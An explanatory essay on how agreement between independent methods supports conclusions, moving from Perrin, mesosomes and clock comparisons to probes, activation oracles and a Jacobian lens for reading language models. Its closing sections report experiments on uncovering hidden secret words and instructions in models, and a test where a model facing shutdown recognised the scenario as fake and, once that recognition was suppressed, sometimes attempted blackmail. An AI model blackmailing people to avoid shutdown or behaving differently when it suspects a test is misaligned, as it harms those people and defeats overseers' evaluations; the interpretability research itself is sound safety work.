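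This is the usual account of Perrin's achievement, and van Fraassen is a prominent critic of it. *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) points out that none of these measurements gives a value of N by itself. Perrin also needed the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, and further assumptions. To use the grains, for example, he assumed that a visible grain has the same average energy as a molecule, which he admitted "cannot be averred without hesitation".

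On van Fraassen's reading, nineteenth-century critics of atomic theory were mostly worried about whether anyone could measure its quantities consistently. Chemists could work out the ratios between the masses of different molecules, but not the masses themselves. Jean-Baptiste Dumas tried to improve the theory by measuring the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, but the resulting atomic weights were inconsistent. In 1836 he said he would like to remove the word "atom" from chemistry. Later physicists had similar trouble with the heat capacities of gases. In one simple model, the ratio between two of these capacities should have been 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4.

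A theory overcomes this problem when people can measure each of its important quantities and different ways of measuring the same quantity agree. Van Fraassen calls the second condition concordance. He thinks Perrin's real achievement was to complete this work for the kinetic theory, not to provide independent evidence that molecules exist. Perrin noted that setting two formulas for Avogadro's number equal leaves a relation between visible things, such as the decay of radium and the motion of grains in a liquid.

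Even if Perrin assumed the theory in order to make his measurements, they could still test it, because they could have disagreed with one another. Van Fraassen illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Clark Glymour. A theory says that a gas's pressure times its volume equals a constant times its temperature. If the first readings of pressure, volume and temperature are 2, 3 and 30, the constant is 0.2. Readings of 3, 1 and 15 give 0.2 again. If the last temperature had been 11, the constant would have come out as 0.27, and the readings would have contradicted the theory even though it was used to calculate the constant.

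Van Fraassen is right that agreement can't test every assumption behind a set of measurements. Perrin usually treated molecules as hard elastic spheres, and his thirteen values did not show that they are. But his methods differed in their other assumptions, and it would be hard to explain why they gave such similar numbers if there were no molecules. The agreement is strong evidence that molecules exist, though not that Perrin described them correctly in every detail.

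### A structure that many laboratories saw

From about 1960 to the early 1980s, many microbiologists believed that some bacteria contain mesosomes, which are small bags of membrane. Only electron microscopes could show them. Because an electron beam requires a vacuum, researchers had to treat the cells with chemical fixatives, usually osmium tetroxide, and protect them from ice damage with substances such as glycol. They then either set the cells in resin and cut thin slices, or froze them quickly and split them along their membranes.

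At first researchers found mesosomes under a variety of conditions. Later they increasingly failed to find them, and experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes and can produce mesosomes. Biologists can use a centrifuge to isolate mitochondria, which are real structures in the cells of higher organisms, but nobody had ever isolated a mesosome. By the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artifacts.

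The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this episode shows that robustness is a poor test of what is real. For 15 years, microscopists had treated images of specimens prepared in several ways as evidence for something that wasn't there. Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that microbiologists believed in mesosomes while the more robust body of evidence supported them, and stopped when the evidence against them became more robust. Her account requires a way to compare the robustness of two bodies of evidence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found one.

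Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects Culp's reading and argues that microbiologists relied on what he calls "reliable process reasoning". They trusted the pictures while they thought the preparation was reliable, and stopped when experiments showed that it wasn't. He thinks that if they had used robustness as their standard, they would never have believed in mesosomes. Marcel Weber takes a similar view and sees the final demonstration as an ordinary causal experiment, which showed that the fixative produced the mesosomes.

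Rasmussen's case is a good reason not to trust a result just because several techniques produce it. It is a weaker objection to the coincidence argument, which requires methods with different sources of error. Slicing and splitting are different techniques, but both could follow the same chemical treatment. Suppose a microbiologist in 1965 had thought there was a 10% chance that fixatives generally produce such bags in cells that have none. Pictures from 100 laboratories using those fixatives would then have had a likelihood ratio of at most 10 in favor of the bags being real.

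Hudson and Weber are probably right about what settled the question, since the effects of the fixatives explained both why mesosomes had appeared and why they were artifacts. But comparing methods also helped, because researchers had become suspicious when mesosomes did not appear under all conditions. A similar problem affects research on bacterial nanotubes, through which cells may exchange material. Balakrishnan, in *Infographic*, traces some of the conflicting results to differences in how researchers prepare and image the bacteria.

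### Methods that rule out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks philosophers have overemphasized independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of small particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants, and later in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx.

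Brown's experiments were far from independent, because he used much the same set-up each time. If something about the water had caused an error once, it would probably have done so again. Yet Perrin cited the experiments as evidence that the motion comes from inside the liquid, and they are good evidence because each new material ruled out another explanation. Other kinds of pollen showed that the motion did not depend on the unusual shape of the first grains, and powdered stone showed that it did not come from a life force in the pollen.

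According to Schupbach, a new method adds support for the favoured explanation when that explanation predicts the same result as before and a surviving rival predicts a different one. Suppose that after the first experiments someone assigns the probabilities in the first column of this table. All the explanations predict that a further species of pollen will move. Powdered stone is certain to move only if the first explanation is true. It would not move if the cause were a life force, and it would have a 50% chance of moving if the unknown explanation were true.

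| Explanation | After the first pollen tests | After another species of pollen moves | After powdered stone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement within the liquid | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| A life force in the pollen | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Something else | 20% | 20% | 25% |

A life force and movement within the liquid could also both have been real, but ruling one out can still make the other more likely. Suppose that the chance of movement within the liquid is 10% if there is a life force, which would explain the motion by itself, and 80% if there isn't. If a life force has a 50% chance of being real, the overall chance of movement within the liquid is 45%. Once powdered stone rules out the life force, that chance rises to 80%.

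This account explains why further laboratories using osmium tetroxide added so little to the case for mesosomes. A picture of cells prepared without fixative would have been much more useful, even if the same laboratory had taken it with the same microscope.

Schupbach's approach is useful when people can name the rival explanation, but less so when they can't, as in the "something else" row of the table. Independence still helps then, because agreement between two methods with few parts in common may rule out a fault that nobody has thought of.

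Philosophers also disagree about whether the approach works for agreement between models. Schupbach cites Elisabeth Lloyd's example of 14 climate models in which greenhouse gases are a key cause of warming. Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account in such cases. Lehtinen argues that agreement between models confirms a result by strengthening its indirect links to evidence, not by directly giving it a high probability. This seems right, since running another model shows what follows from its assumptions and does not by itself add an observation of the climate.

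### When methods disagree

Stegenga accepts that agreement between independent methods is valuable, but he thinks it is much rarer than philosophers suggest. Scientists often develop a new technique because the old ones can't study something, so there may be nothing to compare it with. When they do have an older technique, they may use it to calibrate the new one, and then the two are no longer independent. Historians also tend to write about successes like Perrin's, in which the evidence eventually agreed.

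Stegenga's example of disagreement is how influenza spreads. When he wrote in 2009, clinicians mostly believed that people catch it through close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air. They cited an outbreak on an aeroplane grounded for hours, mathematical models of sneezes, and experiments from the 1960s in which prisoners breathed in the virus through filters. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence creates the problem.

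He distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Results may contradict each other directly, or they may be about such different things that it isn't clear how to compare them. For example, a model of a sneeze and a doctor's experience on a ward are hard to combine without many further assumptions. Attribution methods for neural networks also often disagree, partly because they measure different things.

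*Robust and Discordant Evidence* uses examples from clinical research to defend robustness, or agreement between different methods, as a goal for scientists even when they haven't reached it. Some fields reach it regularly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different methods of DNA sequencing often agree, although they rely on different biochemical processes and theoretical assumptions. Culp used these methods to argue that agreement can break the experimenters' regress.

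People can weigh contradictory results against each other when they know the methods' error rates. Suppose three methods make independent errors and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether or not a case has the feature. If all three give a yes, their combined likelihood ratio is 9 × 4 × 7/3, or 84. If the first method gives a yes and the other two give a no, the ratio is 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96, so the results almost cancel out. Without the error rates, nobody could tell whether to side with the first method or the other two.

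### Finding accuracies without knowing the answers

People can sometimes estimate methods' error rates from how often the methods agree, without knowing the right answer to any case. Suppose three yes-or-no methods test for a feature in the same large set of cases. The first and second agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each method is equally accurate on cases with and without the feature.

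Two methods agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This becomes easier to solve if we double each accuracy and subtract 1. The result, which we can call x, is 0 for a method that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Doubling the agreement between two methods and subtracting 1 then gives the product of their x values:

x₁x₂ = 0.48, x₁x₃ = 0.32, x₂x₃ = 0.24

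Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ is 0.8 and the first method is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.4, so the second method is right 80% of the time and the third 70%.

But x₁ could also be −0.8, because its square is the same. The accuracies would then be 10%, 20% and 30%. The methods would agree exactly as often, because reversing every yes and no in all three leaves them agreeing on the same cases. Agreement alone can't distinguish these two solutions, so users need some outside reason to believe that at least one method is right more often than not.

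The estimates are also sensitive to chance. With 500 cases, the 62% agreement rate is uncertain by about 2 percentage points. If it were 60%, the first method's estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%.

Shared errors distort the estimates much more. Suppose all three methods are 70% accurate, but the first two always make the same mistakes, while the third makes its mistakes independently. The first two agree with each other on 100% of cases and with the third on 58%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for each of the first two methods and 58% for the third, so it overrates the methods that share errors and underrates the only independent check on them.

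Many methods are better at finding a feature than at recognising its absence. To allow for this, users have to estimate each method's sensitivity and false positive rate, along with the share of cases that have the feature. For three methods, that makes seven unknowns. The methods' answers can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so seven of them determine the eighth. Seven frequencies are usually just enough to estimate the seven unknowns if the methods' errors are independent, but no data are left to test that assumption. Medical researchers use calculations like this to assess diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists.

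### The three-cornered hat

People who build the best atomic clocks have a similar problem, because they have no better clock to test them against. They can compare three clocks with each other and use the differences to calculate how unsteady each one is, a method called the three-cornered hat.

The amount of scatter in a clock's errors can be expressed as a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. When two instruments measure the same thing, the true value cancels out of the difference between their readings. If their errors are independent, the variance of that difference is the sum of their error variances. Suppose the differences have variances of 5 between the first and second instruments, 10 between the first and third, and 13 between the second and third. Then

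- v₁ = (5 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 1
- v₂ = (5 + 13 − 10) / 2 = 4
- v₃ = (10 + 13 − 5) / 2 = 9

Now suppose that the first two instruments share part of their error, with a covariance of 1. (Covariance measures how much two errors rise and fall together.) The shared error lowers the variance of their difference by twice the covariance, from 5 to 3. The same formulas now give error variances of 0, 3 and 10. The first instrument appears perfect, the second looks better than it is, and the third looks worse than it is, although its only error is ordinary scatter.

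A larger shared error can be easier to notice. With a covariance of 1.5, the first difference has a variance of 2, and the estimated variance for the first instrument is −0.5. A variance can't be negative, so something is wrong with the data or the assumptions. People who compare clocks sometimes get negative variance estimates.

An error that affects all three instruments equally is harder to detect, because it cancels out of every difference. The three-cornered hat also misses constant errors. If one clock is always exactly five nanoseconds ahead of the others, the differences are larger but don't vary any more. The method therefore measures how much each instrument's errors vary, not how close its average reading is to the truth.

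Scientists who work with satellite data use a related method called triple collocation. They need an extra step because one instrument may respond more strongly than another to the same change. If C₁₂ is the covariance between the readings of the first and second instruments, and C₁₁ is the variance of the first one's readings, its error variance is

C₁₁ − C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃

Suppose the true value has a variance of 16 and the first instrument's error has a variance of 1, so C₁₁ is 17. If the second instrument responds half as strongly as the others, C₁₂ and C₂₃ are both 8, while C₁₃ is 16. The formula gives 17 − 16 = 1, the correct error variance for the first instrument.

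### Dealing with shared errors

Meteorologists have used triple collocation to compare ocean winds from buoys, satellite radar and weather forecasts. A buoy measures the wind at one place, while the radar uses the roughness of the sea to estimate it over a wider area. The forecast is smoother than both and misses small-scale changes in the wind that the buoy and the radar pick up. If meteorologists define the quantity they are measuring as the forecast's smooth wind, those changes count as an error that the buoy and the radar share.

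Meteorologists can correct for this by estimating the size of the shared part from separate information about how wind varies over short distances. In the earlier example, if they knew the covariance was 1, they could add 2 to the first difference variance, raising it from 3 to 5 and giving the correct answers. The result is only as good as the covariance estimate. They also try to avoid creating shared errors. A forecast that already includes the satellite's measurements is not an independent check on the satellite, so they may use one that started before the satellite passed over.

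Adding a fourth method can reveal that some errors are shared. Suppose the errors of the first two instruments still have a covariance of 1, and a fourth instrument has an independent error with a variance of 2. The first instrument's error variance comes out as 0 when calculated from the first, second and third instruments, but as 1 when calculated from the first, third and fourth. The two results would be the same if all the errors were independent.

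The disagreement doesn't show which instruments share an error, though. The data would look the same if the errors of the third and fourth instruments had a covariance of 1, those of the first two were independent, and the four error variances were 0, 3, 10 and 3. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing more about the instruments. In this case it might be enough to know that no instrument is perfect, which would rule out an error variance of 0.

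The most direct check is to test the methods together on cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong on the same case. Suppose two yes-or-no methods are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 2 of 200 known cases. If both are wrong on 10, a yes from both methods has a likelihood ratio of about 17, rather than the 81 it would have if the errors were independent.

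## What probes of neural networks show

Researchers who study neural networks have advantages that Weber and the DNA analysts lacked. They can record and change any number inside a network, and they can make as many blanks as they like, each a network with the same design but random weights. They still have to work out what the numbers mean, and a common tool for this is the probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations.

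### From activations to an accuracy figure

Suppose a researcher wants to know if BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, represents whether a film review is favourable. The researcher takes 1,000 sentences from reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and runs each one through the network. Each of BERT's layers produces 768 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Averaging over the tokens gives one list of 768 numbers for each sentence at each layer.

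A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

The probe classifies a sentence as positive if its score is above zero. If there were only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1 and a constant of −0.2, the score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the probe would classify the sentence as positive.

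Software chooses the weights that make the probe's answers best fit the labels. With 768 weights, a probe can fit almost any labels on 900 sentences, even random ones, so its accuracy on the sentences it learned from means very little. The researcher therefore divides the sentences into ten groups, trains the probe on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been used as the test once. The reported accuracy is the average over the ten tests.

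A probe for a quantity such as latitude works the same way, except that the score itself is the prediction. Researchers usually report the probe's quality as R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

Suppose the probe is right 75% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. People use figures like this to support three different claims:

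- A weighted sum of the activations can reveal the sentiment of a sentence.
- BERT's training put that information there.
- BERT uses the information to produce its output.

The 75% result directly supports the claim about reading the sentiment. How strongly it supports the other two claims depends on how often a probe would do as well on a network that had learned nothing, or on one that ignored the information.

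Researchers first worried that a probe might learn a property itself rather than detect it in the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe could do this only by memorising the labels. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on real grammatical categories may be memorising in both cases. But control tasks test only the probe, and a probe that passes may still find the same property in an untrained network.

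### Comparing a network with random copies of itself

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a test for that problem. They use "dead salmon", after the fish in the brain scanner, for any case in which a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Their test begins with the score of a probe trained on the real network. The researcher then makes B copies of the network with random weights, trains a new probe on each, and calculates

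p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 100 copies, it would come first by luck once in 101 times, so p is about 0.01 if no copy matches or beats it. If five copies match or beat it, p is 6/101, or about 0.06. Twenty copies are enough for a first place to fall below the usual 5% threshold, because 1/21 is about 0.048. By the reasoning used earlier for blanks, coming first among 101 networks supports a likelihood ratio of at most 101 for the claim that training made a difference.

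Méloux and colleagues ran three experiments with B = 100. The first was the sentiment test, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probe on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from the probes on random networks at any layer.

A probe can learn to tell good film reviews from bad ones even when the network has random weights, because those weights scramble a sentence without erasing it. The word "dreadful" produces the same random numbers whenever it enters the network, and these still affect the average for the sentence, so the probe can learn that they go with bad reviews. A probe of BERT should therefore do better than guessing whether or not training taught BERT anything about sentiment. The likelihood ratio of that result, as evidence that training did, is close to 1.

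The experiment doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have shown a clear difference. Averaging over the tokens may also have hidden information that BERT stores at particular words.

The second experiment looked for parts of speech in 500 sentences, using one probe per layer for all words and all grammatical categories. A baseline that always gave the most common category was much easier to beat than the random networks. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by much smaller margins. As Méloux and colleagues point out, the other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes straight from the words. For example, a probe that recognises "the" can label it an article without any information about grammar. The difference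 between the real network's score and the random networks' scores measures what training adds.

The third experiment tested whether latitude and longitude can be predicted from the activations for place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. In the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the networks with random layers.

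The trained layers almost certainly add something, but that doesn't mean they add much. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004, a difference of 0.1 in R² would be 25 standard deviations. Anyone who compared the final layers only with guessing would have credited them with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

The 0.45 also needs its own baseline. Place names contain clues such as "San" and "-burg", and a probe might learn where these clues are common even if the embeddings are random. A researcher would have to randomise the embeddings as well to find out how much of the 0.45 came from training.

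### What each comparison can rule out

Méloux and colleagues recommend choosing a comparison that suits the claim and reporting that choice. A null model is a comparison system that lacks the feature sought but is otherwise similar to the real network. The table shows what it means when the real network does better than each kind of null model.

| Null model | What a better score rules out | What remains possible |
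|---|---|---|
| The real network with shuffled labels | The probe only fitted noise | The words alone explain the score |
| Every weight random | The words and the network's design are enough | The embeddings did all the learning |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The embeddings alone explain the score | The network never uses the information |
| One random layer | That layer's training makes no difference | The later layers only failed on unfamiliar input |
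| A partly trained copy | The property was already as readable at that stage | The network never uses the information |

Another null model applies the same random rotation to all the activations, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. This is useful for testing claims about particular neurons or directions, since the rotation should destroy whatever was special about them. It doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score.

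None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's output changes. One way is to remove the part of an activation that the probe reads:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

Here w·h is the weighted sum from the probe, without its constant. After the change, the probe gives every sentence the same score. If the network's output then changes in the expected way, while removing a random direction has little effect, the network probably used something along the probe's direction. If the output stays the same, the network may not use the property, or it may have another copy that the probe does not read.

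### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues admit that beating a random network is a weak test. They distinguish four ways an explanation of a network can fail, and comparison with random networks helps with only some of them.

- Estimation error means that the result depends on the particular sentences, the random starting point or the number of tests. In one demonstration, the researchers compared many components of a random BERT's activations with sentiment, and some correlations passed the 5% threshold. They did not expect these to survive a correction for the number of tests.
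- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. If a property is present when exactly one of two numbers is high, for example, no weighted sum of the two can identify it, so a linear probe may miss something the network represents clearly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Two probes may have the same accuracy but very different weights, so the weights don't show where the network keeps the property. This is a much bigger problem for circuits and sparse autoencoders, which try to describe the network's internal parts.
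- A mismatch between measurement and claim means that the researcher measured one thing and drew a conclusion about another, such as when a paper reports that a network computes a property because a probe can read it.

More data and standard corrections reduce estimation error, and well-chosen null models reveal many mismatches. These methods help little when several explanations fit the data equally well (non-identifiability), because a wrong explanation that fits perfectly will also outperform a random-network baseline.

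Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how much a probe can memorise, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. Others think that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which researchers have to discover. The reply to them is that they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals. Both replies are reasonable, but a better method can prevent an error that a test would only detect.

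If a probe reliably catches harmful requests in new conversations, its user has no pressing need to know whether training put the relevant information in the network. Comparing the network with a random one can still be useful, because equally good results from the random network would suggest that a simple list of words might work too.

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them. They also argue that the tests can be run with little computation. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining, and researchers can reuse saved activations.

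### Training one network to describe another

A linear probe answers only the question that its makers trained it on. An activation oracle, the language model that answers questions about another model's activations, can take any question in plain English. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

- The target model reads a conversation with a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives the activations and answers questions about the instruction.
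- The target reads a text, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether its sentiment is positive.
- The target reads a passage, and the oracle receives activations from up to 20 tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after them.

The right answers in this training describe texts and instructions, because nobody has correct descriptions of the target's computations. An oracle that learns to reconstruct the text from the activations, and then answers from the text, will therefore do well in training.

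Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on information that was missing from the text. With models trained to hint at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the network. In another test, the oracle identified a secret instruction that a model had received in code and was following 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of their three tests of secrets, though, the oracle did worse than a method that doesn't look inside the model and instead has it continue a sentence that begins with words like "The secret is".

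These oracles are better at supporting a suspicion than at dismissing one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding the word "moon", and that an oracle would name it 21% of the time if so and never otherwise. If the oracle doesn't name it, the likelihood ratio is 0.79, and the probability falls only to 44%. If the oracle does name it, the strength of the evidence depends on how often it outputs "moon" for models with a different secret or none.

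### Whether descriptions go beyond the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examined earlier tools of this kind, which it calls verbalizers. One, Latent Interpretation Tuning, trains a model on questions about activations, much as activation oracles are trained. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model with no extra training. Researchers had tested both with factual questions. For example, after the target model read a country's name, they asked the tool which currency that country uses.

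Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the text, but not the activations. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the copy was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained verbalizer, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were also right about 64% of the time.

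The equal scores leave open whether the verbalizer was reconstructing the text, because a tool that conveyed nothing about the target's own processing would have passed this test just as easily.

As a test, the researchers taught target models facts about imaginary people, so that the facts were in the models' weights but not in the text. They used three sets of facts. In the first, a person's country tended to match their name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the names, and in the third, they made up both the people and the facts. The table shows how often each method gave the right country.

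| Facts taught to the target | Trained verbalizer | Ordinary model with only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Country matches the name | 72% | 36% |
| Facts shuffled among the names | 3% | 2% |
| Invented people and facts | 0% | 0% |

A test with shuffled facts makes the 72% less impressive. The target had learned the shuffled facts, but the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better, apparently because it was guessing from the names.

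Li and colleagues also ran a control in which they taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target it read. A faithful verbalizer should have got none of the answers right. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it got 27% right, compared with 24% in a similar test in which the target had learned the facts too. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only a few possible answers. But a right answer was about equally likely whether or not the target knew the fact, so it was no evidence that the target did.

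These experiments used fairly small models and mostly question-answering tasks, and activation oracles have broader training than the verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts about 100 imaginary people. Their oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without any oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The shuffled facts could not be guessed from the names, so this is much better evidence that an oracle can sometimes convey information found only in the target's weights. But the oracles for the open models were usually wrong, while the fine-tuned models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so an oracle is worth using only when a model doesn't answer or its answers can't be trusted.

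*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can appear perfect by reconstructing the text, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes using better training conversations, including text that the target wrote, and activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes what a network represents from what an oracle can put into words, which is another reason not to treat an oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent. Torrielli and colleagues cite a test of published oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too general to check.

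### A lens for words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations with the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces. The method does not require training a probe or a second language model. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

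For each layer, the researchers calculated how much each number in the final layer would change if they slightly changed each number in an activation. They averaged these rates over 1,000 prompts, and over all pairs of an earlier position and the same or a later one, to get a single table of numbers, J. To read an activation h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Ranking the tokens by these numbers gives a list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. For example, when the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lists for the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor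 the answer.

The lens doesn't learn from labels, so it can't memorise them as a probe can, and it doesn't use a second model that could add its own knowledge. Its errors come from treating the rest of the network as a simple weighted sum, using one average for every context, and having entries only for single tokens. It also measures the model's tendency to say a word, and saying that "the model is thinking about spiders" is a further claim.

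In one experiment, researchers told models to think about a topic, such as citrus fruit, while copying out an unrelated sentence. "Orange" then appeared in the lens during the copying. The researchers also ran the task without the instruction, which is close to a blank, and the target words almost never appeared. The words did sometimes appear when the models were told to ignore the topic, so a word in the lens may mean only that the prompt contained something related to it.

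### Testing whether the model uses those words

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, a similar swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

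Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model computed the animal before the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

A more demanding control tested whether any representation of the concept would have worked as well. The researchers derived a direction for each concept without using the lens and split it into two parts. One part was a combination of a few lens directions; they call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The other part was the remainder, which made up most of the original direction. They then swapped concepts using each part separately.

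| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item the model had thought of | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, the researchers made all the changes equally large, and a change succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely outputs. In the two-step questions, a change succeeded if the new answer became the most likely one. In both tasks, the small part inside the J-space had far more effect than the larger part outside it. When the part outside had an effect, holding the J-space fixed removed nearly all of that effect, which therefore seems to have passed through the J-space too.

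The naming result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens picks out directions by how strongly they affect the model's output. The two-step result is better evidence, because the exchanged word was not itself the answer, and the model still used it to compute a new answer.

### Words in the lens that the model does not use

The same paper gives a clear example of information that researchers can read but the network does not use for the task at hand. The model read eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the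 passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence among the Spanish ones.

A researcher who relied only on the lens would have had the same evidence in all four tasks that the model was using what the lens showed, and would have been wrong about two of them. The model must have represented the language in some other way when it continued the passage.

Finding nothing with the lens is also hard to interpret. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that either those layers contain nothing the model is ready to put into words, or the lens doesn't work there. They tried to settle this without the lens by feeding the model a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about the depth where the lens starts to give meaningful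 words, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other. This suggests that something changes at that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model is ready to put into words.

### From a reading to a claim about the model

The J-space has been compared to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, a theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. The exchange experiments support part of this comparison. For instance, exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about capitals, languages and continents. But in 192 attempts across 16 kinds of question, the exchange worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked worst for small numbers, and it is unclear whether the model handles those elsewhere or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

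Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, were invited to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They call the finding a landmark but say that one important feature, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, "remains to be fully demonstrated". The blended country names are partial evidence of this feature.

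The paper also reports that removing the ten strongest lens directions made the model describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language, while disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect. This shows that those directions influence how the model writes about experience, but not that the original descriptions were accurate. The language became flatter in the same way when the model described an imaginary person opening a letter.

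Anthropic's researchers also used the lens to look for hidden intentions. As with the voxels in the salmon scan, searching more places makes a chance match more likely. If readings are independent and a word such as "fake" gets into the top few words by chance in one of every 10,000, there is a 94% chance that it will appear somewhere in a transcript of 2,000 tokens read at 14 layers. Finding it at a point chosen in advance, such as where the model invents a result, is much better evidence.

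One of these cases again concerns whether a model takes a task for a test. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fakes, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

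If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered half of the 360 runs would be about 1 in 10,000. The true chance is higher, because the runs came from only six prompts and were not fully independent. The result is still stronger evidence than a reading alone, such as the autoencoder's 26%, because changing the representation changed what the model did.

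The removal may simply have made the model worse at reasoning about the situation. Comparing it with the removal of 30 unrelated words would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model at all. The model did not attempt blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, so recognising a test can't be the main reason for its good behaviour here, unless the removal left much of that recognition intact.

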